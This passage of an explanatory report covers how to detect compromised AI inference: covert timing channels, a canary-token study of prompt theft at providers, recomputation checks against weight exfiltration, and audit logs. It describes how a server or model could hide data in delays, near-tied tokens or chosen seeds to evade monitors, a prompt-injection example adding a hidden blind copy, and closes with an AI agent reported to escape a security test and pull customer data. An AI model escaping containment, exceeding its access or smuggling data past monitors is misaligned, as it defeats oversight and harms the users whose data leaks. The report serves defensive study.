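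Gaps also tend to vary together, because congestion that delays one packet usually delays the next few. If the correlation between neighbouring gaps is 0.8 and fades steadily with distance, nine gaps provide about as much information as one independent gap, so the number required rises from 270 to roughly 2,400.

Changing load is a worse problem because more measurements don't solve it. If a server's average reply time normally rises by 2 ms when it gets busy in the afternoon, an auditor who measured the baseline in the morning will flag an uncompromised server, and collecting more data will only make the auditor more confident in the wrong result.

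The remedy is to measure the baseline at the same time as the suspect traffic. This takes about 540 gaps from each instead of 270 from one, because both averages are uncertain. The main difficulty, however, is finding a baseline. Gu and colleagues could produce one whenever they wanted by sending a new string to the same server. An auditor who suspects that every request passes through a compromised machine has no uncompromised route for comparison. Another provider's server may have different hardware and customers, and timings recorded before the suspected compromise may be out of date.

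### Could a server send data through delays?

A compromised server could also use its delays as a covert channel. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of a language-model server doing this, but the work on caches suggests it is feasible. Yan and Zhang put their defence in a gateway between the model and the user, which can delay a whole reply by a chosen amount while the model keeps running at full speed. An intruder who controlled such a gateway could send a 0 by passing a reply on promptly and a 1 by delaying it.

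A compromised assistant that leaked one bit per reply through timing or size would need 256 replies to send a 256-bit encryption key. But an accomplice would only need to watch the encrypted traffic, whereas reading a message hidden in the wording requires access to the text. Rewording the reply after it arrived wouldn't stop the leak, because the accomplice would already have observed its timing and size.

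A server could send more information by varying the gaps between tokens, and the auditor's arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much. With 10 ms of random variation, an accomplice who accepts a 5% error rate needs about 270 gaps to read one bit if the server uses 2 ms delays, but only about three if it uses 20 ms delays. With the longer delays, a 300-token reply could carry around 100 bits, minus those used for error correction. Over a connection as noisy as the one between Qatar and Sweden, even 20 ms delays would carry only about one bit per reply.

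Longer delays are also easier for an auditor to notice. If half the gaps are 20 ms longer, the average rises by 10 ms. Under the example's assumptions, an auditor who knew the normal average would need only about 11 gaps to detect this. A careful sender could avoid this by choosing delays that follow the server's normal distribution, much as a perfect hiding scheme chooses words. Yan and Zhang found that normal delays are hard to imitate convincingly because they change constantly with load. An intruder inside the server has an advantage over the auditor because the intruder can measure the load directly.

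A customer who doesn't want to rely on detection can route replies through a trusted machine that collects each one and releases it all at once. This hides the time gaps between parts of a reply from anyone watching the connection after that machine, but not from someone watching between it and the server. It also makes users wait for the full reply, and unless the machine adds a delay, the total time still reveals roughly how long the reply was.

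## Two million planted secrets and the companies between user and model

A company can copy a conversation without changing or delaying the reply. In 2026, HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, used canary tokens (unique fake secrets) to look for such copying.

### Who handles a prompt

Many customers use models through inference providers, which host models on their own or rented machines and charge for each request. Developers often reach these providers through a router such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many providers. Requests can also pass through another company before they reach the router. In *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*, Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues announced on 16 November 2026 that language-model requests made through Hugging Face now go through OpenRouter, which chooses among more than 80 providers.

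People who use a finished product may not know that these companies exist. A breach at the provider Fireworks AI exposed some users' chats with Notion AI, the assistant in a note-taking program, as Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*.

Many providers offer zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts and replies after processing a request. The promise covers only storage, so it does not protect against an intruder who copies prompts as they arrive. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) adds that the promise binds only the company that receives the request, although the prompt may pass through several others that can each read all of it.

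### How a planted secret identifies a leak

Between July and November, Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained its own planted secrets, which Cornelißen (2026) lists in *Dragos* as keys to Amazon's cloud service AWS, server names, web addresses and passwords. The AWS keys worked, but they opened empty accounts that logged everything anyone did there, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026).

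Suppose the team sends a key to one provider in a single request, and someone later tries to log in with it. Nobody could have guessed the key, and no other prompt contained it, so somebody must have read that request. The team can then look up which model, router and privacy setting the request used.

A single stolen key identifies only the route it took, because either the router or the provider could have leaked it. Comparing many keys narrows down the source. If someone uses keys sent to one provider through two routers, but none of the keys sent through those routers to other providers, that provider is the likely source. A leak from Dragos's own records should have exposed keys meant for every provider.

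A login with a planted key is also very unlikely to be a false alarm, so it is convincing evidence of a leak even when leaks are rare. An opened link is weaker evidence, because security software may open it to check for malware, and an assistant with web access may open it as part of its job.

The team also traced the route of requests by including in each one a link to an image on a Dragos server. Any system that fetched the image revealed its internet address and the time of the fetch. Slightly faulty requests revealed more. When a router receives an error from the next company in the chain, it wraps that error in one of its own, so the final message contains traces of each company that handled the request. These error messages are outputs, so a customer could in principle learn something about the route from them.

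KBY Technologies reports that Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and that several hundred included a system Dragos couldn't identify. The customer can't know who can read the prompt on an unidentified system, though the system isn't necessarily malicious.

### Thefts at three providers

Dragos found signs of theft at three providers, the earliest from mid-July. None of the providers knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, someone stole every request the team had sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October. These requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys, each sent only once.

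The meaning of "every request" depends on how Dragos chose the windows. If it defined them by the times of the stolen requests, that choice partly explains the 100%. Even so, an unbroken run of stolen requests suggests that the thief was copying all the traffic at those times. Dragos considers it almost certain that the thief also copied real customers' requests, since the provider processed them alongside the bait. That inference is reasonable, but the canaries can't show how many customers lost data or what the thief did with it.

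Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the thief was copying requests as they entered the provider's systems, though KBY Technologies stresses that nobody has confirmed the cause. If Dragos is right, the thief had the prompts before any retention setting could take effect.

According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the thief tested some of the keys within hours, looked for stored files and more passwords, and tried to add new users to the accounts to keep access. This activity produced tens of thousands of requests to AWS.

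Dragos also suspects that one attacker broke into two of the providers, because someone used secrets from both almost immediately, and from the same rented server. The speed makes it less likely that two thieves sold their data to the same buyer.

In the two smaller cases, some of the stolen requests had the zero-data-retention setting. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

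### Leaks that needed no break-in

Anyone with access to a model can resell it on an open inference marketplace, where requests go to the seller with the lowest price. Dragos found that some sellers had turned on logging and kept customers' requests.

The people who used the secrets planted in the marketplace looked like individuals on home internet connections. One, on a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in to the servers named in them. The same machine tested several AWS keys, including one that Dragos had never meant for the marketplace but had sent through a router that was quietly forwarding some of its traffic there. The router's operator has since told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped.

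Dragos's third finding is that between July and October, an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened links from more than half of the prompts the team sent to its models. For requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, the share was about two-thirds. There is no sign that these settings helped, but the higher share doesn't show that they made matters worse, because the marked requests may have gone to different models or by different routes.

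The same systems opened links from prompts that the team had sent to American companies reselling the laboratory's models, so choosing an American host would not have kept a customer's prompts away from the laboratory.

People saw at least one of the links. Twenty-four days after the team sent a prompt, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and within two minutes three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos concludes that whoever posted the link was reading a stored copy of the full prompt, because Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters. However, the poster could also have found the full link in a stored list of links. The poster might also have been staff investigating Dragos's report, since Dragos had already contacted the provider about that link.

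### What the companies confirmed

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), published on 22 November, reports that the company removed three providers and withdrew zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which connects to one model at one provider. Some of these endpoints had appeared in Dragos's findings, but others lost the status as a precaution, so not all 125 had been found to break a promise about data retention. OpenRouter notified potentially affected customers and said that the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It is now adapting Dragos's method for regular use and checking whether providers forward requests to third parties.

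OpenRouter removed three providers and Dragos believes three were breached, but neither company named them, and they may not be the same three. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) lists three companies that were apparently the ones removed, but its source for the list is a post on X.

One provider, Together AI, has confirmed a theft. Its notice to customers, *Security event* (2026), says the incident involved some of the prompts they sent in June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had collected samples of requests to three models for software testing. An AI coding agent then published a password to the stored samples, and an outsider downloaded them. The samples included five planted decoys. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* adds that the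 outsider tested secrets found in the samples.

Together AI's account would fit the earliest of Dragos's three cases, but this is a guess. The account describes a different kind of leak from the one Dragos infers for late October. The outsider took stored prompts, and a provider that didn't store them would have had none to take.

At another provider, an intruder could get at live requests too. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how the intruder exploited a flaw in the software that runs the company's models. On 8 November, the intruder could have watched requests as one server processed them, including those in the company's confidential mode. The report doesn't establish that the intruder copied any.

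MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, responded to OpenRouter's announcement on 24 November. It said a security monitor had extracted links from some requests forwarded by other companies, stored the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them. Some of those requests were marked for zero data retention. MiniMax said it had found no sign, apart from the opened links, that prompts or replies had reached third parties. It has turned off the monitor on the forwarding routes it has confirmed.

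This explanation closely matches what Dragos observed at the unnamed laboratory, though that doesn't prove the laboratory is MiniMax. A monitor that opens links would also be less sinister than a laboratory collecting its customers' prompts. But a link can itself be a secret, for example when it opens a private document. The customers had also asked MiniMax or its resellers not to keep anything. MiniMax has since deleted the stored links, which protects customers but makes its account harder to check. Whether providers should keep such records is disputed.

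Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advised customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed.

### Leaks from the chat page itself

A prompt can also leak before it reaches an AI company's servers. Of 42 chat platforms measured in October 2026, 21 leaked conversation titles to outside trackers and nine leaked users' prompts word for word. Trackers are code from advertising and analytics companies that a website includes in its pages.

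Chat platforms commonly name a conversation after its subject and show that name as the page title in the browser tab. Trackers routinely report the title of the page they are on, so someone who asks about chest pain after starting a new medicine may reveal this to an advertising company without clicking on anything.

Testers can detect this by adding software to a browser to record every request a page sends. The recording has to happen inside the browser, before the requests are encrypted. Testers type a distinctive sentence into the chat, then search the recorded requests for that sentence and for the conversation's title. They also have to search for common encodings of the text, because a tracker may encode it before sending it. The destination of each request shows which company received the data.

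Unlike a canary, this method detects data being sent even if the recipient never uses it. But it covers only what the browser sends, so it misses any prompt that a platform's own server passes to an advertiser.

### What the replies could have shown

| Leak | What the user would normally have seen | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts at providers | An ordinary answer, or an error if the provider rejected the request | Someone used the planted keys |
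| Marketplace sellers | An ordinary answer | Someone tried planted passwords and keys |
| The Chinese laboratory | An ordinary answer | Its systems opened planted links |
| Trackers on chat pages | An ordinary answer | The browser recorded the outgoing requests |

The requests that the provider rejected produced no answer, so even a perfect test of the model's text would have missed the theft in those cases.

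Dragos did find one seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, which its replies might have revealed. If the seller reported token counts honestly, a customer could have noticed that a ten-word question was billed as about 1,000 tokens. The added text might also have changed the answers enough for a comparison like Wu and colleagues' test of relays to detect. But either finding would only have shown that the seller altered prompts, not that anyone kept them.

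Strange answers are a poor reason to suspect a leak, because providers running the same model can get very different results. In *So you want to use OpenRouter?*, Moustafa (2026) reports that DeepSeek's own service scored 90% on a test of scientific knowledge and 81% on a test of using tools, while another company running the same weights scored 75% and 58%. Moustafa attributes the gaps to differences in numerical precision, optimisations and bugs. A customer who took low scores as a sign of theft would suspect providers that were merely careless and miss an intruder at a competent one.

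### Why silence proves little

A canary raises an alarm only if someone uses it. Suppose a thief copies a share *c* of the prompts that pass through a provider and tries a share *u* of the secrets in them. If each prompt has the same independent chance of setting off an alarm, an auditor who sends *n* prompts gets at least one alarm with probability

1 − (1 − cu)ⁿ

If the thief copies 1% of prompts and tries 10% of the secrets, the auditor needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of an alarm. Two million prompts spread evenly over 2,000 routes is 1,000 per route, and an audit of that size would miss this thief 37% of the time. A thief who wants business plans and ignores passwords would never set off an alarm, however many prompts the auditor sent.

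Copying that happens in short bursts is even harder to catch, because the auditor has to be sending prompts at the right time. An auditor who stopped in September would have missed the bursts in late October. Evidence of copying can also appear long after the prompt. One large American provider was still opening a planted link more than two months after the team sent its only request containing that link.

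The choice of bait also affects what a study can detect. The thieves at the providers tried the AWS keys, the person in France began with server passwords, and the laboratory's systems opened links. A study that planted only AWS keys might have found nothing at the laboratory. Now that Moore has published the method, thieves also have reason to be more careful about which secrets they try.

Customers can plant canaries in their own traffic, as Dragos recommends, and treat any use of one as a break-in. This tests the route their real prompts take, which may differ from the route an outside auditor's prompts take. They can also ask OpenRouter to use only endpoints with zero data retention, or choose the provider themselves. Opting out of training isn't enough, because it doesn't exclude providers that store prompts for other purposes. The safest course is to keep passwords and private links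 out of prompts, since someone could be reading them even if no canary is ever used.

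## Checking replies by recomputing them on a trusted machine

A customer who can run the same model on a trusted machine can compare its replies with those from the service. This checks whether a reply came from the model the customer paid for and whether a server altered it on the way. Planted secrets don't show either, though they can expose a thief who uses them.

### Comparing samples of replies

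Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the check as a question of whether two sets of text come from the same distribution. The customer sends the same prompts several times each to the provider and to a reference copy of the model. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, the customer counts the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the two sets is

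distance = (average matches within the reference set) + (average matches within the provider's set) − 2 × (average matches between the sets)

Suppose the reference replies match one another at 12 positions on average, the provider's replies match one another at 14, and replies from different sets match at only 10. The distance is then 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. The distance should be close to zero if both machines run the same model. The customer shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time to find out how large a distance chance could produce.

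The test caught altered models a median of 77.4% of the time at a false-positive rate of 5%, using 25 prompts and ten replies to each, with at most 50 tokens per reply. Some of these models carried a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. Others were quantised, meaning the weights were stored less precisely to make the model cheaper to run. The test was weak at detecting the mildest quantisation, from 32 bits per number to 16. It also detected extra training on computer code more than half the time, although the prompts were passages from Wikipedia. Similarly, training Lamerton and Roger's models to favour a politician left a measurable trace in everyday conversation.

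In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1.

A provider could recognise an audit that repeats every prompt ten times and send its requests to the genuine model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid this by sending 100 ordinary prompts once each. They generate 100 replies to each prompt with the reference model, then rank the provider's reply among them by how unlikely its words are under that model. If the provider runs the same model, its replies are equally likely to land at any rank. This test reliably detected hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules. It caught 4-bit quantisation only some of the time and mostly missed 8-bit quantisation.

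A flagged difference can be trivial. Zhu and colleagues found that the older test flagged one provider every time because the provider left out the space at the start of each reply.

Neither test can detect a server that hides messages using Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' method, which leaves the frequency of every word unchanged. Detecting such a server requires knowing which word the software should have picked on a particular occasion.

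### Recomputing one word

The seed should fix a model's reply to a given prompt, so Rinberg and colleagues use the seed to catch an intruder who controls the server that runs the model. The provider records every prompt, reply and seed, and a trusted machine recomputes a random sample of the replies to check them. Their main concern is an intruder who smuggles out the model's weights, but the check works the same way if the intruder smuggles out a user's password.

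Many servers pick tokens by the Gumbel-max method. The software uses the seed to produce a random number u between 0 and 1 for each candidate token and converts it into a noise value g. It then picks the token with the highest total of ln p + g, where p is the model's probability for that token. Over many seeds, each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires. Take the reply that has reached "Thanks for your":

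| Token | p | ln p | u | g = −ln(−ln u) | ln p + g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| message | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.42 | 0.14 | −0.55 |
| email | 0.25 | −1.39 | 0.70 | 1.03 | −0.36 |
| note | 0.25 | −1.39 | 0.22 | −0.41 | −1.80 |

With this seed, the server should write "email", which scores about 0.2 higher than "message" and about 1.4 higher than "note". An intruder whose code requires "message" has to override the draw. "Message" is the most likely word here, so a reader would find nothing odd about it, but anyone who repeats the calculation will find that this seed doesn't produce it.

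The trusted machine processes the prompt and the finished reply together in one pass and works out which token should have come next at each position. This is several times faster than generating the reply again. It also allows the comparison to continue after a mismatch. If the machine generated its own reply and wrote "email" where the server wrote "message", the two replies would soon differ too much to compare token by token.

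### Why honest servers sometimes disagree

Computers round their results, so the order in which a chip adds up numbers slightly affects the total. That order can depend on the type of chip and on how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different replies, but in their own experiments individual tokens agreed over 98% of the time. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that the disagreements tend to occur where two tokens are nearly tied.

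Rinberg and colleagues therefore score each token by how likely it is that rounding alone made it win. Suppose rounding shifts the gap between "email" and "message" by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. With only those two words in contention, the score for "message" is

score = Φ(−0.196 / 0.1) ≈ 0.025

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. Rounding would produce "message" about 2.5% of the time. For "note", the score is practically zero. The provider sets a threshold, and the check accepts any token that scores above it.

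On the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of honest tokens got the worst possible score, so Rinberg and colleagues added a second check. A token that fails the first check counts as "suspicious" if it is among the model's top few candidates before the random draw, and as "dangerous" if it isn't.

### What a dishonest server could still hide

An intruder who wants to stay unnoticed can still choose among the accepted tokens. If only "email" is acceptable, the choice carries no information. If "message" is acceptable too, it carries one bit. Whatever code the intruder uses,

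hidden bits ≤ Σ log₂(number of acceptable tokens at each position)

A suspicious token could carry up to three bits of information if the cut-off is the top eight candidates. A dangerous token could carry about 16 bits, because it could be almost any token in the vocabulary.

For a rough estimate, Rinberg and colleagues suppose that 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one. A 300-token reply could then hide about six bits, and a 256-bit encryption key would take about 43 replies instead of one. The estimate assumes that the intruder can't search through many possible replies for one with unusually many near-ties.

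Researchers tested the check on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. With the check in place on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model, an intruder could smuggle out less than 0.5% as much data as without it. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

The one-day figure assumes that the server sends out a terabyte a day and that all of it is stolen data. (The paper once gives the traffic as "1000Gb", which would mean gigabits, but its arithmetic only works with gigabytes.) A thief who had to write plausible text would be slower even without a check. At one bit per four-letter token, the theft would take about a month, and 200 days is only about six times as long.

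The false-positive rate is unclear. The paper's abstract gives a rate below 10⁻² (1%), but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent (0.01%), and the paper reports its results only as graphs. At 1%, an honest 300-token reply would contain about three wrongly flagged tokens, whereas at 0.01%, about 97% of such replies would contain none.

### When to raise an alarm

Rinberg and colleagues left providers to decide how many flagged tokens should trigger an investigation. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, used simulations to test the simplest rule, raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. Within 250 replies, this rule raised a false alarm on at least 98% of honest servers. An honest server sometimes draws an unlikely token, which can count as dangerous if rounding makes the two machines disagree on that draw. The rule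 also missed every server that hid messages without knowing the seed, because those servers chose tokens near the top of the model's list, and such tokens count only as suspicious.

Their alternative works like a series of bets against the server's honesty. They first measure, on trusted machines, how often an honest reply contains a mismatch with a gap above a certain size. The bettor starts with one unit of money, and each new reply multiplies it by

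1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of the honest rate, and λ is the size of the bet, which the bettor sets before seeing the reply. The alarm goes off if one unit grows to 200. If the server is honest, the bettor can't expect to gain, so the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 0.5% for a bad estimate of q brings the total to 1%. The guarantee no longer holds if the mix of prompts or the server's software changes after the calibration.

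This test caught every server without the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 replies depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. A server with the seed is harder to catch because it can send its messages using only near-ties. On Qwen3-32B, the test always caught such a server when it leaked 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 replies. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, where replies from uncompromised servers contain more mismatches, it never caught one within 250 replies, even at 0.030 bits per token. At about 280 tokens per reply, that server could have leaked roughly 2,000 bits, or about eight encryption keys, so recomputation protects a terabyte of weights much better than a single password.

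A provider could shrink this hiding place by making its servers reproduce their results exactly. *EigenAI* (2026), a company's description of its own system, reports that 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip matched bit for bit, though another type of chip gave slightly different numbers. *MarginGate*'s method uses a slower, exact calculation to repeat only the steps where the top choices are nearly tied. On two models it repeated 15% to 19% of the steps, but the method has been shown to work only at temperature zero.

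### Catching a cheaper model

A dishonest provider may only want to save money. To catch such providers, Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR, which recomputes tokens in the same way but averages the gaps over many tokens. The table shows how well it separated altered servers running Qwen3-30B-A3B from honest ones with the false-positive rate kept below 1%. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

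| Change to the server | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights cut to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored working data cut to 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The paper's main result, a score above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit quantisation within 300 tokens, was calculated without a limit on false positives. The method missed the change in temperature because the honest servers used different types of chip, which made their outputs differ from one another. When the trusted machine had the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. A mismatch between a reply and its recomputation is better evidence of a substituted model than a change in speed is.

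Sampling at temperature zero involves no random draw, so a customer can run the check without a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B this way, with 2,000 prompts each. Two gave results consistent with the precision they advertised. The other three differed more from the reference, but two of them used an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass the check by running the genuine model only when a customer asks for temperature zero.

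### Fingerprints and cryptographic proofs

Two other kinds of check need more help from the provider.

| Method | Cost | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing samples | 100 to 250 replies from the provider, plus replies from a reference model | The provider's replies resemble the stated model's |
| Activation fingerprint | Extra data with each reply, plus a recomputation | The stated model has processed this text, whoever wrote it |
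| Recomputing with the seed | A recomputation, plus access to the seeds | The stated model and seed produced these words, apart from near-ties |
| Cryptographic proof | Many minutes of computing per token for a mid-sized model | The provider carried out the stated calculation |

An activation fingerprint is a compressed record of the model's internal activity, which the provider sends with the reply. It can reveal a difference even where the words agree, so Karvonen and colleagues could detect 4-bit quantisation from two tokens. But a server could produce any text, run it through the genuine model afterwards and send a perfect fingerprint. An intruder hiding messages in the choice of words would easily pass the check this way, though the method wouldn't help a provider trying to save money, which would still have to run the expensive model.

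A cryptographic proof lets a customer confirm a calculation without repeating it or trusting the machine that did it. Karvonen and colleagues cite two systems that generate such proofs for language models. One took about 13 minutes per token for a model with 13 billion parameters, and the other took about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion. At the faster rate, proving a 2,000-token reply would take about 18 days.

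Proving only part of the work takes less time. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) splits a calculation into chunks and proves a random selection. For a small model called TinyLlama and a text of at most eight tokens, proving seven of the 47 chunks took 277 seconds, compared with 1,256 seconds for all of them. The selection would include a given faulty chunk only about 11% of the time. *IMMACULATE* (2026) instead proves a random sample of requests. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and each proof has only a 1% chance of exposing a dishonest reply, about 3,000 proofs give a 95% chance of catching the provider, which is little work for a service with billions of requests a day.

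### A tampered server or tampered weights

Even a perfect proof shows only that a server ran the model correctly. If someone trained a model to favour one supplier before its developer released it, the trusted machine would have the same weights, so it would recompute the same biased recommendation and report a match. Meier and colleagues' password-hiding models would also pass, because they hide the secret even when the server runs them correctly. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't cover a model that leaks its weights as intended behaviour.

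The check can catch altered weights if the trusted machine has the originals. If an intruder swaps the weights on one server, its replies will differ from the trusted machine's wherever the two versions behave differently. If the tampering happened during the original training, there may be no untampered version to compare against.

The result also depends on which prompt the trusted machine receives. If it gets only what the user typed, an instruction that a relay secretly added will tend to cause mismatches. If it gets everything the model read, including an email with planted instructions, a hijacked assistant's reply will match. Recomputing replies can't reveal a thief who only copies prompts, like those Dragos caught.

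### Who holds the seeds and the model

Whoever runs the full check needs the weights, the seeds and a complete record of what the server sent. For a closed model, normally only the provider has all three, so customers have to take its word. Customers of an open model can run the check themselves if the provider shares its seeds and the exact procedure for turning them into random numbers.

The intruder must not be able to choose the seed. A server that can try several hundred seeds for each reply can send about eight bits by using a seed whose correct reply happens to encode them, and every word will still match the trusted machine's output. Customers could prevent this by setting the seeds themselves, which Karvonen and colleagues want providers to allow. But Rinberg and colleagues advise against letting users set seeds, because their tighter limits on leakage hold only if the intruder's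 accomplice, who may be a user, doesn't know the seed.

The intruder also must not know which replies the provider will check. If 1% of replies carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, but an intruder who could predict the sample would hide data only in other replies.

No provider appears to have published results from running this check on its own traffic. Rinberg and colleagues thank an adviser for insights from implementing the scheme in "real-world settings" but give no details. Keri Warr of Anthropic is an author of their paper, of *DiFR* and of the 2026 study of alarms.

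An outside auditor needs a record that the provider can't rewrite. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to create one for checking compliance with future AI treaties. Devices on the cables into and out of a data centre would convert all the traffic into hashes, short codes that change if the data change. The auditor would later pick some of the hashes, and the provider would have to send the matching data to a separate facility, which would recompute the replies without showing them to the auditor. If the provider had misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of revealing it. The devices would also retime the packets so that a server couldn't hide messages in the delays between them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration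 device in a few months.

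## What logs record, and what defenders have found in them

A company that can't recompute its assistant's replies may still have a log of what the assistant read and did. The log can show actions the user never saw, such as a blind copy on an email. But many systems leave the most useful details out of their logs by default.

### What a typical record contains

OpenTelemetry is an open project that publishes common formats for software logs so that tools from different companies can read them. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists what a program should record when it calls a language model. A span is the record of one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, with its start and end times.

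Microsoft 365 Copilot has its own audit log, which needs no extra set-up if a company already uses Microsoft's auditing. The table compares the OpenTelemetry format with the main Copilot fields that Microsoft describes.

| Detail | OpenTelemetry | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply | Off by default | An ID for each message, without the text |
| Operator's standing instructions | Off by default | Not listed |
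| Retrieved documents | Off by default | Name, location and sensitivity label of each file |
| Model | Name requested and name reported | Name, version and publisher |
| Tools | Names on, arguments and results off by default | Names and versions of plug-ins |
| Time | Start and end of each operation | Time of the interaction |
| Network destination | Address of the model's server | Not listed |
| Warning signs | Errors | Flags for prompt injection and for attempts to make Copilot break its rules |

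OpenTelemetry leaves the text out because it is often sensitive, takes up a lot of space and may fall under privacy law. For live products, it recommends keeping the text in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference in the log. It labelled these conventions as in development, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to their new location, so the defaults may change.

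A company that turns on every logging option can still miss important information. The conventions specify at least an ID and a relevance score for each retrieved document, but not its text. If the document was a web page that has since changed, an investigator can't tell what the assistant read. Logging software may also cut off the part of a long message that matters. The logged model name is only as reliable as whoever supplied it, so the log won't reveal a relay that sells a cheaper model under that name.

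Investigators can't read a Copilot conversation from the audit log alone. For assistants that companies build with Copilot Studio, Microsoft offers a separate tool that tries to retrieve the chat text behind an audit event. According to Microsoft, the log also doesn't identify the user's device or cover Copilot in Teams when transcripts are off. If employees use another company's AI application, Microsoft's system records that use only if their employer turns on paid logging, and it keeps the records for 180 days.

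Some records exist only at the provider, including logs of web requests sent from its own servers, like those in the ShadowLeak attack. The provider also has the token probabilities, the seeds (unless the customer set them) and the server logs that could show who else read a prompt.

If a request passes through several companies, each may keep a different part of the record. OpenRouter sorts its model providers into three groups: those that don't routinely store prompts, those that may store them only to prevent abuse, and those that store them for a stated period and may train on them. Search engines and other tools the assistant uses have their own policies.

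### Following one email through the logs

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise a supplier's contract and email the summary to a colleague, Priya. The contract contains a hidden instruction to send a blind copy to an outside address. The company has switched on every field, and its logs contain these entries:

| Time | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Assistant | Prompt: summarise the contract and email the summary to Priya |
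| 09:14:03 | Assistant | Document retrieved: the supplier's contract |
| 09:14:04 | Assistant | Model called: the usual name and version |
| 09:14:09 | Assistant | Email tool called: to Priya, blind copy to an unknown address |
| 09:14:10 | Mail server | Message accepted for Priya and the unknown address |
| 09:14:11 | Assistant | Tool result: sent |
| 09:14:12 | Assistant | Reply: the summary has gone to Priya |

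The tool call at 09:14:09 reveals the theft, and the document retrieved six seconds earlier is the obvious place to look for the cause. With OpenTelemetry's default settings, the log would show only that the assistant had used the email tool, as it does all day, but the mail server's log would still contain the unknown address.

Now suppose the contract is harmless but the email plug-in is malicious, like postmark-mcp. The assistant tells the plug-in to email only Priya, so every entry in the assistant's log is normal. The plug-in then adds the blind copy, and only the mail server's log contains the outside address.

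To catch a malicious plug-in, the company could flag any email that the mail server sent to an address missing from the tool call. Mailing lists and forwarding rules will cause some false alarms, but there should be far fewer than if the company flagged every new address. Employees write to new customers and suppliers all the time, so if the assistant sends 5,000 emails a day and 2% go to new addresses, somebody would have to check 100 alerts a day.

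That rule would miss the hidden instruction in the contract, because the outside address appears in both logs. The company has to compare the tool call with the employee's request to catch it. That comparison is harder to automate, since people write things like "send it to the team" and the software has to identify the recipients.

Other compromises leave every log entry looking normal. If someone trained the model to favour the supplier, the log will contain an ordinary request, the right document and a slightly too favourable summary. If the model hides a password in its wording, the log will contain an exact copy of the reply that carries it, but that reply will look like any other. A thief who copies prompts at the provider leaves no trace in the customer's logs.

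Stored replies still help against the first two of these, because an auditor can run statistical tests on them later. The tests need the text of many conversations, so a company that kept only OpenTelemetry's default fields or Copilot's audit entries would have nothing to test.

### What brought recent cases to light

In October 2026, the software company WorkOS noticed an intrusion because of an unusual number of requests to its customer database. According to the company's timeline, given in Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), the first confirmed access was on 25 October. On 30 October the intruder retrieved records in bulk. WorkOS noticed the traffic that day, traced it to an internal sales tool and closed public access. A researcher later came forward and said that the intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from a security test.

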